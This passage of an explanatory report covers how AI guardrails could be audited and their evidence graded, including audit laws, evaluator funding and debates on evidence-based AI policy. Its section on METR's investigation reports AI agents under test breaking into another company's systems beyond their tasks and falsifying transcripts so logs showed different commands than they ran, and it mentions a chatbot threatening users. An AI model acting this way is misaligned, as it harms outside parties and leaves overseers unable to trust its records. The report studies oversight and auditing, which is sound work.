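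Under this definition, an auditor would verify a claim such as OpenAI's 65% fall in undesired responses by checking the underlying counts. To evaluate the company's practice, the auditor would have to judge whether the remaining failure rate is acceptable, which requires a standard that somebody has already set. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that audits can't work without meaningful standards and strong incentives to comply with them.

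They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level | What the auditor assesses | Access required | Possible today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A particular system, over a limited period | Some non-public information, with heavy reliance on what the company supplies | Yes, the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | The system and risks across the company | More non-public information, so that the auditor takes fewer statements on trust | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
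| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Broader still, with few assumptions left unchecked | No |
| AAL-4 | The same, continuously | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | No |

The information given to auditors could include the model's internal workings, training processes and use of computing power, as well as governance records and interviews with staff. A company could protect its secrets by showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on its own premises.

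Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover whole companies because a sound component can be part of an unsafe organisation. For example, the parental alert's detector might catch 90% of crises in every test, while alerts wait until morning because too few human reviewers work at night. An auditor who tested only the software would pass it, but would find the delay if allowed to read the staff rota and interview the reviewers.

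They also want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the conditions behind them change, since a company may replace a model within weeks. They count facilitation of self-harm among the risks auditors should examine, so the alert falls within an audit's scope.

Many of the 2026 paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain work if audits became common. The paper still acknowledges the costs and what auditors can't yet do. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) cautions that it is still "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. Giving assessors access to a company's files doesn't solve this problem.

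### How deep the auditor has to look

Some claims about the alert would be easy to audit. If the company promises to notify parents within an hour of a reviewer's decision, an auditor could check 300 past alerts drawn at random. If all of them arrived in time, the true failure rate is probably below 1%, by the rule of three.

Missed crises are much harder to find. In the earlier example of a million teenagers, the detector left about 989,000 unflagged in a given week, 100 of whom were in crisis. An auditor who read the conversations of 10,000 unflagged teenagers, chosen at random, would expect to find about one missed case.

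The auditor could find more missed cases by sampling more heavily from conversations that the detector scored just below its threshold, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sample. The auditor would need the detector's scores as well as the conversations. An auditor with limited access could therefore confirm that alerts arrive on time but learn almost nothing about the teenagers the detector misses.

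Even full access would not show that the alert had reduced injuries unless the company had kept a comparison group. If the company has run a trial, an auditor can confirm that it assigned families at random, followed its published plan and left nobody out of the count, which outside scholars often can't do.

### What the current rules would verify

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). California and New York already had similar laws on transparency and reporting, but neither required these audits. The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its audit requirement follows a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

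According to a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft, the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, checks whether the developer complies with its own safety framework, and produces a report that is published in redacted form within 30 days. Such an audit could catch cases like xAI's release of Grok 4 without the test results the company had promised in its framework.

But a developer can pass an audit by promising little. None of the frameworks reviewed by Stelling and colleagues set a numerical target for misuse safeguards. Without one, an auditor can confirm only that the company followed its own procedure. The Illinois fines, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, give developers another reason to keep their promises vague.

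Governor Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 813 on 9 September 2026. The law creates "independent verification organisations", auditors whom the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. Under the enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no company has to hire one, and a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the rules for recognising them. The audits defined in the law examine the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. The organisations must report each year on their methods and changes in their funding, but this law doesn't require them to publish their findings.

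Fox-Sowell (2026) reports in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* that a companion law, AB 1405, sets up a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Virginia legislators have also introduced bills on verification organisations, according to a tracker by the law firm Steptoe (2026).

The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, opposed SB 813 partly because applicants need not show a record of comparable work or independent validation of their methods. The enacted text requires neither, although the agency could still add such requirements. The group also objected that courts may treat an audit as relevant evidence when someone sues over harm, which would pressure companies to obtain one. Its members have an interest in avoiding that pressure. The greater danger for the public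 is that a company buys a lenient audit and uses it to defend itself before a jury.

The audit most closely related to the parental alert is the one under Adam's Law, California's new law on children and companion chatbots. In August, Steptoe said the bill required these audits to be independent, but they check only compliance.

The most recent commitment is a national one, which the White House announced on 3 December 2026. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December to "monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company will also aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance by 31 January 2027. The commitments fall under an accord the companies signed in September. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors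 to 'monitor model safety'* that they remain voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish.

| Rule | Compulsory? | What the auditor would verify | Does that include reduced harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, audits from 2028 | Yes, for large developers | Compliance with the developer's own framework | Only if the framework promises it |
| California, SB 813 | No | Controls needed to comply with state law | Only if another state law requires it |
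| California, Adam's Law | Yes, for companion chatbots | Compliance with child-safety duties | No |
| White House accord | No | "Model safety", not further defined | Not stated |

In December, the companies responded to AI agents that hack by promising internal controls meant to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Nothing announced so far would have an auditor check whether a chatbot's crisis referrals or alerts help anyone.

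### Who chooses, pays and can silence the evaluator

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found and, unusually, the terms they worked under.

OpenAI chose the evaluators and the dates they could examine. The review did not cover OpenAI's own inquiry or planned fixes. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety research group, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report.

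The free credits paid for analysis that the investigators could not easily have done by hand. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and three people working for six days would each have had to read about 70 a day. They therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that the analysis ran on a model from the same family as the ones that carried out the attack. Like filters trained on similar data, the investigating model may share blind spots with the models it examines. Perrigo (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that the researchers themselves warned that this dependence could weaken the investigation.

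The records were also imperfect, because agents had worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsifications of this kind. Auditors of such systems have to check the logs before relying on them.

OpenAI's power to redact limited what the public can read. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, with some of the rest paraphrased. Evaluators can disclose that material is missing even when they can't publish it, as METR did by marking cuts in the text and stating on the cover that, apart from those cuts, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

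METR also depends on good relations with companies, and it worried that a harsh report might discourage others from inviting investigators. It acknowledges that this pressure affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

The findings don't seem slanted in OpenAI's favour. METR reported that about 700 agents took part in the attack and that many recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. OpenAI also brought the team back twice, the second time to supply a fuller set of transcripts after METR had complained of gaps. Readers can place a good deal of trust in what the investigators reported seeing. They have less reason to be reassured about subjects the report doesn't cover, especially whether OpenAI's fixes work, since METR had no mandate to test them.

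According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic has since gone further by placing six METR employees in its offices with access to internal tools, though it can require some sensitive findings to be redacted. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared such a team to the supervisors regulators place inside banks.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison with bank supervision. He argues that METR has too few staff and too many personal ties to the industry, and he quotes METR's disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. His best argument is that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Only a law or a contract that the company can't cancel at will could change that, and stricter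 rules about friendships would not. Still, six people with internal tools will see things that no customer can, so the arrangement may still be worth having even if it doesn't count as supervision.

### Ways to pay for evaluation

The research group Transluce depends on donations. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its 2025 revenue came from employees of Anthropic and 6% from employees of OpenAI, all as personal gifts without conditions. Transluce gives funders no editorial control, holds no shares in AI developers and had carried out no paid evaluations by November 2026. But employees of AI companies often own shares in them, so more than a third of Transluce's revenue came from people who may lose money if a finding hurts their employer. Transluce publishes the percentages, so readers can judge this possible conflict of interest for themselves.

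| Who pays | Example | Main danger | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company, to an auditor it picks | Permitted under SB 813 | Strict auditors lose clients | A ban on fees that depend on the result, which SB 813 includes |
| The company, in computing credits only | METR at OpenAI | The evaluator needs the next invitation and relies on the company's tools | Computing power from a public source |
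| Donors | Transluce | Donors' wealth may depend on the company | Published percentages and recusal |
| Taxpayers | AISI | Political pressure, and no right of entry | Legal powers and fixed publication dates |
| All companies, through a common fund | Pollution audits in Gujarat | Whoever runs the fund may favour somebody | Random assignment and repeat checks |

SB 813's ban on payment by results is weaker than it looks, because an auditor on a fixed fee still knows that the client can choose another auditor next year.

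The common fund has the best evidence behind it, though from a different industry. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a randomised trial with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit. In the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less.

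The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the payment model contributed. A smokestack reading is far easier to repeat than an assessment of a chatbot. But the trial is rare evidence that better auditing reduced the harm itself, and a state that already registers AI auditors could copy the design. It would have to pay for repeat checks and stop companies from choosing their own auditors.

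### Which supplier suits which link

Each of the four links from a guardrail to less harm calls for a different mix of access and independence.

| Link | Best-placed supplier | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The guardrail operates as described | Auditors, and civil society groups testing as customers | Technical records, and protection from account bans |
| 2. It changes what the system does | The company, with an auditor checking its counts, or a government institute for dangerous abilities | Random samples of logs, and a copy of the model without safeguards |
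| 3. That changes what people do or suffer | Scholars | A company willing to assign the guardrail by chance |
| 4. Total harm falls once side effects are counted | Scholars working with health authorities | Records that include people who left the product |

For the parental alert, no single supplier could provide the evidence for the last two links. The company would have to randomise families, a university team would hold the published plan and analyse the results, and hospitals would supply injury records. An auditor would check that the company's list of which families had the alert was accurate.

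A filter on biological weapons needs a different arrangement because nobody can count the attacks it prevents. A government institute comes closest to measuring its effect, since it can compare the model with and without its safeguards and may know more than a company does about who is trying to build such weapons. Scholars can measure how much the unguarded model helps volunteers with harmless tasks. The number of attacks prevented would still have to be estimated from those measurements.

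## Grading the evidence and deciding whether to act

Suppose a regulator has one large trial of the parental alert, three small trials that the company paid for, a comparison of regions and a survey of parents. These differ in quality and don't fully agree. Medicine has a standard method for combining such evidence, called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Guideline writers use it to rate how certain they are of a treatment's effect, and then to decide how firmly to recommend the treatment.

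### How GRADE works

Reviewers using GRADE rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. They rate the whole body of evidence on one outcome at a time, for undesirable outcomes as well as desirable ones, according to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, while evidence from studies without randomisation starts at low because the people who got the treatment may differ from the others in ways that nobody measured.

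Five problems can lower the rating, usually by one level each and sometimes by two.

| Problem | What it would look like for a guardrail |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Many families leave the study, and nobody knows what happened to them |
| Imprecision | The range of plausible effects is too wide to support a decision |
| Inconsistency | Studies disagree and nobody can explain why |
| Indirectness | The study measured a proxy, or tested a version that the company has since replaced |
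| Publication bias | Companies published the studies that went well |

Publication bias can be severe. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an investigation of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the American drug regulator. The regulator considered 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 with negative or doubtful results, 22 were not published and 11 were published as if they were positive. A doctor who read every published trial would have seen 48 successes and 3 failures, although barely half of the trials had succeeded. Guyatt and colleagues advise suspecting publication bias whenever the available studies are all small and mostly funded by industry.

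Reviewers can also raise the rating of a well-run non-randomised study if its effect is large. The rating can rise one level if the treatment halves or doubles a risk, and two levels if it changes the risk more than fivefold, because a hidden difference between the groups is unlikely to explain so large an effect. A steady rise in effect with dose can count in a study's favour too, but it can mislead. Several studies found more pancreatic cancer among people who drank more coffee, but the cause turned out to be smoking, because heavy smokers also drank more coffee.

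### Grading the parental alert

In this invented trial, 200,000 teenagers have the alert for six months and 200,000 see only a crisis helpline. In the helpline group, 600 need medical care for self-injury (30 per 10,000), compared with 520 in the alert group (26 per 10,000). The alert seems to prevent 4 such cases per 10,000 teenagers, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 7.3.

The company had set 3 fewer injuries per 10,000 as the smallest effect worth having. Under the rules in *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the rating depends on the question reviewers ask. If they ask whether the alert prevents any injuries, they can keep the rating at high because the whole range shows a benefit. If they ask whether it prevents at least 3 per 10,000, they must lower the rating one level, to moderate, because the range extends below 3.

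The families knew whether they had the alert, but that matters less for injuries in medical records than it would for feelings reported in a survey. The company may also have changed its model since the trial. Diabetes guideline writers face the same difficulty with glucose monitors, which keep improving, as Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues (2025) note in *Core GRADE 5*. If a bench test shows that the new detector flags much the same messages as the old one, reviewers could reasonably keep the rating unchanged.

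The regulator's other studies rate lower as evidence that the alert reduces injuries.

| Evidence | Starts at | Reasons to lower it | Ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large trial that counted injuries | High | Imprecision | Moderate |
| Three small company-funded trials that counted teenagers who told an adult | High | One or two levels for using a proxy, one for suspected publication bias | Low or very low |
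| Comparison of regions with and without the alert | Low | The launch regions were already improving faster | Very low |
| Survey of parents who got an alert | Low | No comparison group | Very low |

In the earlier regional example, the alert seemed to cut serious cases by about a fifth, far less than the halving that could raise the rating. The three weaker kinds of evidence are not strong evidence even when combined, so the regulator should base its view of injuries on the large trial.

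Evidence about harms needs its own rating. Suppose the trial also surveyed 1,000 suicidal teenagers, and 40% of those with the alert had told somebody about their thoughts, compared with 42% of those without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 8 percentage points lower with the alert to 4 points higher. If families consider a 3-point change important, the data are compatible with both an important harm and an important benefit. GRADE users would normally lower the rating by two levels for that imprecision, from high to low.

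Some harms are much easier to establish because measuring them doesn't require a control group. Only people who have a colonoscopy can suffer its complications, so a study of more than 97,000 patients gave sound estimates of bleeding and perforation without one. Similarly, parents can punish a child because of an alert only if they received one. A careful, confidential survey of teenagers whose parents were alerted could therefore produce strong evidence on punishment without a trial, so a company can't use the cost of a trial as an excuse for lacking that evidence.

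The last step is to turn the ratings into a recommendation. According to *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025), a strong recommendation generally needs evidence of high or moderate certainty and benefits that clearly outweigh the harms. Otherwise the recommendation is conditional, which leaves room for people to choose differently. In this example, the evidence on injuries is of moderate certainty, but nobody can rule out that the alert silences some teenagers. That supports offering the alert to families with an honest explanation, but it doesn't yet support a legal mandate, which resembles a strong recommendation because it leaves families no choice.

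GRADE is poorly suited to biological weapons filters because the only evidence is indirect, such as red-team results. The rating would probably stay low or very low however good the filter was. A low rating means that the filter's effect is uncertain, not that the filter fails. Guyatt and colleagues insist that even very uncertain evidence is a better basis for a decision than none. People disagree about whether governments should legislate on evidence this uncertain.

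### Solid evidence before new rules

Martin Casado is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with a financial interest in lightly regulated technology. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (Casado, 2024), he argues that governments should add rules for AI only once they understand its marginal risk compared with existing computer systems, which the law already covers. He says earlier fears about AI were mostly not borne out. Critics thought OpenAI's GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, but far more powerful models had since been in use for years with, in his view, minimal effect on security threats. People also feared that deepfakes would skew the 2024 American election, but he found no meaningful example.

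His best argument is that mistaken rules cause harm of their own. Attempts to build official backdoors into encryption, for instance, may have made people less secure. Effort spent on an imaginary danger also can't be spent on a real one.

But past false alarms don't show that the next one will be false. Since Casado wrote, AI agents under test at OpenAI have broken into another company's systems. He also defines marginal risk more narrowly than most researchers do, as a new class of risk that requires a fundamental shift in policy. A chatbot that made an old kind of fraud ten times as common might not qualify.

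Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue for caution about drastic intervention, but they don't assume that AI is safe or that governments should do nothing. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they make reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy and recommend resilience, meaning defences spread across society. They believe that drastic measures based on fear of uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters worse. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they warn that governments which don't invest heavily in resilience may be forced into measures that are "more onerous and less effective", such as trying to stop the spread of advanced models.

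### Policy that speeds up evidence

Rishi Bommasani and 19 other scholars, including Narayanan, proposed a different approach in the journal *Science* in July 2025. Bommasani explains in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025) that governments should use policy to produce evidence faster, so that a lack of it doesn't stop them from acting. Companies would disclose more about how they reduce risks. Outsiders would test models before release and publish the test conditions, such as how much time and access they had. Researchers who test products in good faith would have legal protection.

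The group also wants governments to favour measures backed by good evidence, wherever they act in the chain of events leading to harm. Someone who gets instructions for a biological weapon from a chatbot still has to buy materials. Checks on sellers would help against both that person and an attacker who never used AI, so they would be useful even if it's unclear how much AI adds to the risk.

This answers Casado on an important point, because much of the evidence he wants is in companies' files and waiting will not bring it out. Bommasani also accepts that opponents of regulation have used demands for evidence to block it. But the proposal is less useful to a legislator who must decide this year about a danger that experts disagree about.

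### The case against a high bar

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell develop that objection in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They don't oppose evidence, but they argue that requiring strong evidence before acting leads policymakers to systematically neglect some risks, because the evidence that reaches them is already biased. They list six sources of this bias.

| Source of bias | Their example |
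|---|---|
| Companies choose what to disclose | Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023 |
| Some effects are easier to measure | Openly prejudiced statements by a model are easy to count, subtle associations are not |
| Some harms have no precedent | The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the one that destroyed it |
| Researchers come from a narrow group | Western work on fairness can overlook caste and religion in India |
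| The field prizes performance | An analysis of 100 influential papers found far more about how well systems work than about users' rights |
| Industry pays for research | Most computer science academics in one study had taken money from large technology companies or worked for them |

In the Challenger example, nine successes in nine independent attempts are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%, at the usual 95% confidence. The engineers' clean record was therefore weak evidence of safety. The point about industry money is harder to assess because the figures cover academics in general, not studies of guardrails.

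Casper and colleagues also describe a "deny and delay" playbook. In disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, industries funded doubtful science and then insisted that the evidence was too weak to justify action. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who helped run such a campaign, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

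The tobacco case supports a narrower lesson than Green's. The U.S. Surgeon General reported in 1964 that average male smokers were nine to ten times as likely as non-smokers to develop lung cancer. Under today's GRADE rules, an effect that large would raise the rating of evidence from non-randomised studies by two levels, to high. A demanding standard, honestly applied, would have supported action against smoking, but the industry kept changing the standard. Ozone depletion is a better precedent for acting early, because scientists predicted it before anyone had detected it.

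Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues argue that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but is a reason to adopt a process rule because that rule will help to supply the missing evidence.

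They propose 15 such goals. Nine require documentation of matters such as internal and external risk assessments, monitoring after launch, and security and shutdown procedures. Two more would let the public see redacted versions of those documents and let courts compare a company's records with those of its peers. The other four are a government institute for AI, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports, and labels on AI-generated content. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues found nine of the 15 fully in place in the European Union and one in the United States. American states have since added some, including California's incident reports and the Illinois audits.

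### How the positions answer one another

A sceptic like Casado could reply that paperwork also costs money, and that a duty to register models is the first step towards a duty to ask permission. Casper and colleagues answer that the leading companies have already promised the most burdensome steps, such as risk assessments. They also argue that if the documents later lead to stricter rules, it will be because lawmakers found the contents persuasive. This is a good answer for large developers but a weaker one for smaller firms that have promised nothing, so it matters how large a developer must be before the duties apply.

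Casper and colleagues call the milestones in an earlier article by Bommasani and 16 others (2024) "unworkably vague" and point out that five of its authors had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. The *Science* paper partly addresses both complaints by making specific recommendations and listing its authors' company ties. Several of those recommendations closely resemble the 15 goals.

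Some process rules are also less neutral than Casper and colleagues suggest. They favour labels because these help investigators trace content, but labels also make readers doubt true headlines. More generally, none of the 15 goals requires a comparison group, so a company could document its risks, report its incidents and publish its monitoring data without anyone learning whether its guardrails reduce harm. An evidence-seeking policy for guardrails would have to require such a comparison.

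Bommasani's group and Casper's largely agree on disclosure and outside testing, and Narayanan and Kapoor's goal of reducing uncertainty also supports both. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) takes a similar middle position. It counts prediction, technical analysis and historical experience as evidence alongside observed harm, and it calls for independent checks on companies' safety claims.

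The remaining disagreement is about costly, binding rules against harms that haven't happened yet, and it is partly about who has to prove what. Casado treats the rule as the new intervention, so its supporters must show that it works. Someone who treats the AI system as the new intervention would ask its maker to show that it is safe, as drug companies must before selling a medicine. Evidence can't settle which view to take, but comparing the harm from adopting an unnecessary rule with the harm from failing to adopt a necessary one can help.

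### How high the bar should be

Suppose a guardrail has a chance p of working. If it works, it prevents B harms, and if it doesn't, it causes C harms, including the loss of useful service expressed in the same units. Adopting it does more good than harm on average when:

p > C ÷ (B + C)

| Guardrail | B | C | Chance of working needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious danger, mild side effects | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
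| Serious danger, substantial side effects | 100 | 50 | 33% |
| Small danger, substantial side effects | 10 | 50 | 83% |

A company can also act on weaker evidence if it can withdraw the guardrail later. If the figures in the middle row are yearly totals, a guardrail that nobody can withdraw would, over three years, prevent 300 harms if it works or cause 150 if it fails, so it again needs a 33% chance of working. If the company can discover a failure and withdraw the guardrail after one year, the possible damage falls to 50 harms and the required chance to 14%.

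The danger can also be irreversible, so it should take less evidence to justify a check before the release of a downloadable model than to justify the same check on a model that runs on the company's own servers.

Medical guideline panels make similar allowances. MAGICapp's guide *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence* lists five situations in which weak evidence can justify a strong recommendation. In one, the World Health Organization strongly recommended the drug oseltamivir for avian flu based on indirect evidence from seasonal flu, because the disease killed so many patients and no effective alternative existed. In another, an international panel strongly recommended against a drug combination for a lung disease because it was known to cause harm and had no proven benefit. In all five, the panel would have little to regret if it turned out to be wrong.

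The formula becomes dangerous when B is enormous and p is a guess. A one in 10,000 chance of preventing a million deaths counts as 100 lives saved, and an advocate can produce such a figure for almost any rule. Narayanan and Kapoor object to such estimates because no past data exist to calibrate them. A sensible safeguard is to require evidence for the links that can be tested, such as whether the filter stops skilled attackers, and to limit what the public must give up based on links that can't be tested.

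### A three-year decision

A company or a legislature often has a better option than adopting a guardrail or waiting. In this invented example, a guardrail has a 40% chance of preventing 100 harms a year, a 40% chance of doing nothing and a 20% chance of causing 50 harms a year. On average, it would prevent 30 harms a year (0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 50), or 90 over the three years the decision covers.

| Choice | First year | Next two years | Harms prevented on average |
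|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt for everyone and keep it | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Test for a year with nobody protected, then adopt only if it works | 0 | 0.4 × 200 = 80 | 80 |
| Randomise half the users for a year, then adopt only if it works | 15 | 80 | 95 |

Compared with immediate adoption, randomising prevents 15 fewer harms in the first year, because half the users go without the guardrail, but 20 more later, by removing a guardrail that might be doing damage. The net advantage of 5 is small enough to depend on the assumptions that one year gives a certain answer, that the trial costs nothing, that the effect stays constant, that the two groups don't influence each other and that all harms are equally bad. Changing the figures can also change the ranking of the options.

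| Change | Adopt at once | Test first | Randomise half |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 80 | 95 |
| The decision covers two years | 60 | 40 | 55 |
| The decision covers five years | 150 | 160 | 175 |
| The guardrail can't cause harm (60% chance it does nothing) | 120 | 80 | 100 |
| If harmful, it causes 250 harms a year | −30 | 80 | 75 |

Immediate adoption is best when the guardrail can't hurt anyone or will soon be obsolete. Testing first is best when the guardrail would do more harm than good on average, because even half the users are then too many to expose. Waiting is useful only if somebody is running a test. Doing nothing for a year and then adopting without new evidence prevents 60 harms instead of 90.

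Real trials also produce wrong results. Suppose the trial has an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the guardrail works. The totals then differ greatly between three rules for deciding, based on the result, whether to keep the guardrail after the first year.

| Keep the guardrail if | Chance of keeping one that works | Chance of keeping a harmful one | Harms prevented on average |
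|---|---|---|---|
| The benefit is significant at the 0.5% level | 50% | Almost 0% | 55 |
| The benefit is significant at the 5% level | 80% | Almost 0% | 79 |
| The best estimate shows any benefit | Almost 100% | 8% | 93 |

Randomising does worse than adopting at once under either significance test, because the company discards too many guardrails that work. Strict thresholds protect a scientific field from false claims, but the best estimate is a better guide to whether to keep a cheap guardrail. The third rule would also keep a useless guardrail about half the time, which does no harm here but would matter if the guardrail were expensive or blocked useful answers.

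A company could also protect more than half its users by giving the guardrail to a random 90% in the first year. The average would then rise from 95 to 107 if the trial gave a certain answer. Because the comparison group is smaller, the trial would need about 2.8 times as many users in total to be equally precise. A product with hundreds of millions of users often has enough.

### Laws that expire or respond to evidence

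A legislature can't easily withdraw a rule, but it can decide in advance when the rule will end or be reviewed. An expiry clause ends a law on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it, while a review clause keeps the law in force but requires someone to reconsider it. Either clause would have made New York's reminder rule easier to correct.

The choice between an expiry clause and a review clause determines whether a rule lapses or stays in force if nobody acts. Expiry suits a costly or intrusive rule with weak evidence, because its supporters must make the case again to keep it. A review clause is much safer for a filter on biological weapons, because a delayed vote under an expiry clause could remove the protection.

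Neither clause helps if nobody has any evidence by the expiry date. The law should therefore also require an evaluation and specify the outcome, the comparison group, who will analyse the results and which records companies must hand over. For example, a legislature could require the parental alert for a randomly chosen half of linked accounts in the first year, with results due six months before the expiry date. Companies that dislike a rule would have a reason to supply poor data so that it lapses. To remove that reason, the law could automatically extend the rule for any company that fails to provide its records.

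For dangers that haven't yet appeared, governments can use if-then commitments. The newsletter Transformer gives a formula from the analyst Holden Karnofsky: if a model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place. If a model could replace an expert adviser on biological weapons, for example, its developer would have to guard it against theft and make sure that determined users couldn't get such advice. Protections become compulsory only once a test shows they are needed, so people who disagree about whether the danger will ever come can agree on the rule now. A sceptic expects it to burden developers little, since they would only have to write a plan and keep testing.

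Companies can make such commitments voluntarily, governments can require companies to write and follow their own, or governments can write them. Transformer favours the second option because companies under competitive pressure tend to break voluntary promises, and nobody knows enough yet to set the right triggers in law. It also advises setting up the framework before a model crosses a trigger, because a new law might take another two years. However, companies that write their own triggers can make them vague, as seen in the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored.

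A trigger also needs a default for inconclusive tests. Suppose a rule had tied extra protections to whether AI at least doubled novices' success in the laboratory. The 2025 trial of novices could neither confirm nor rule out a doubling. The protections would therefore have applied if the rule required them until a doubling was ruled out, but not if it required them only after a doubling was confirmed. If the possible harm is catastrophic and the protections are easy to remove, the better default is to require them until the harm is ruled out and to set a date for a larger trial.
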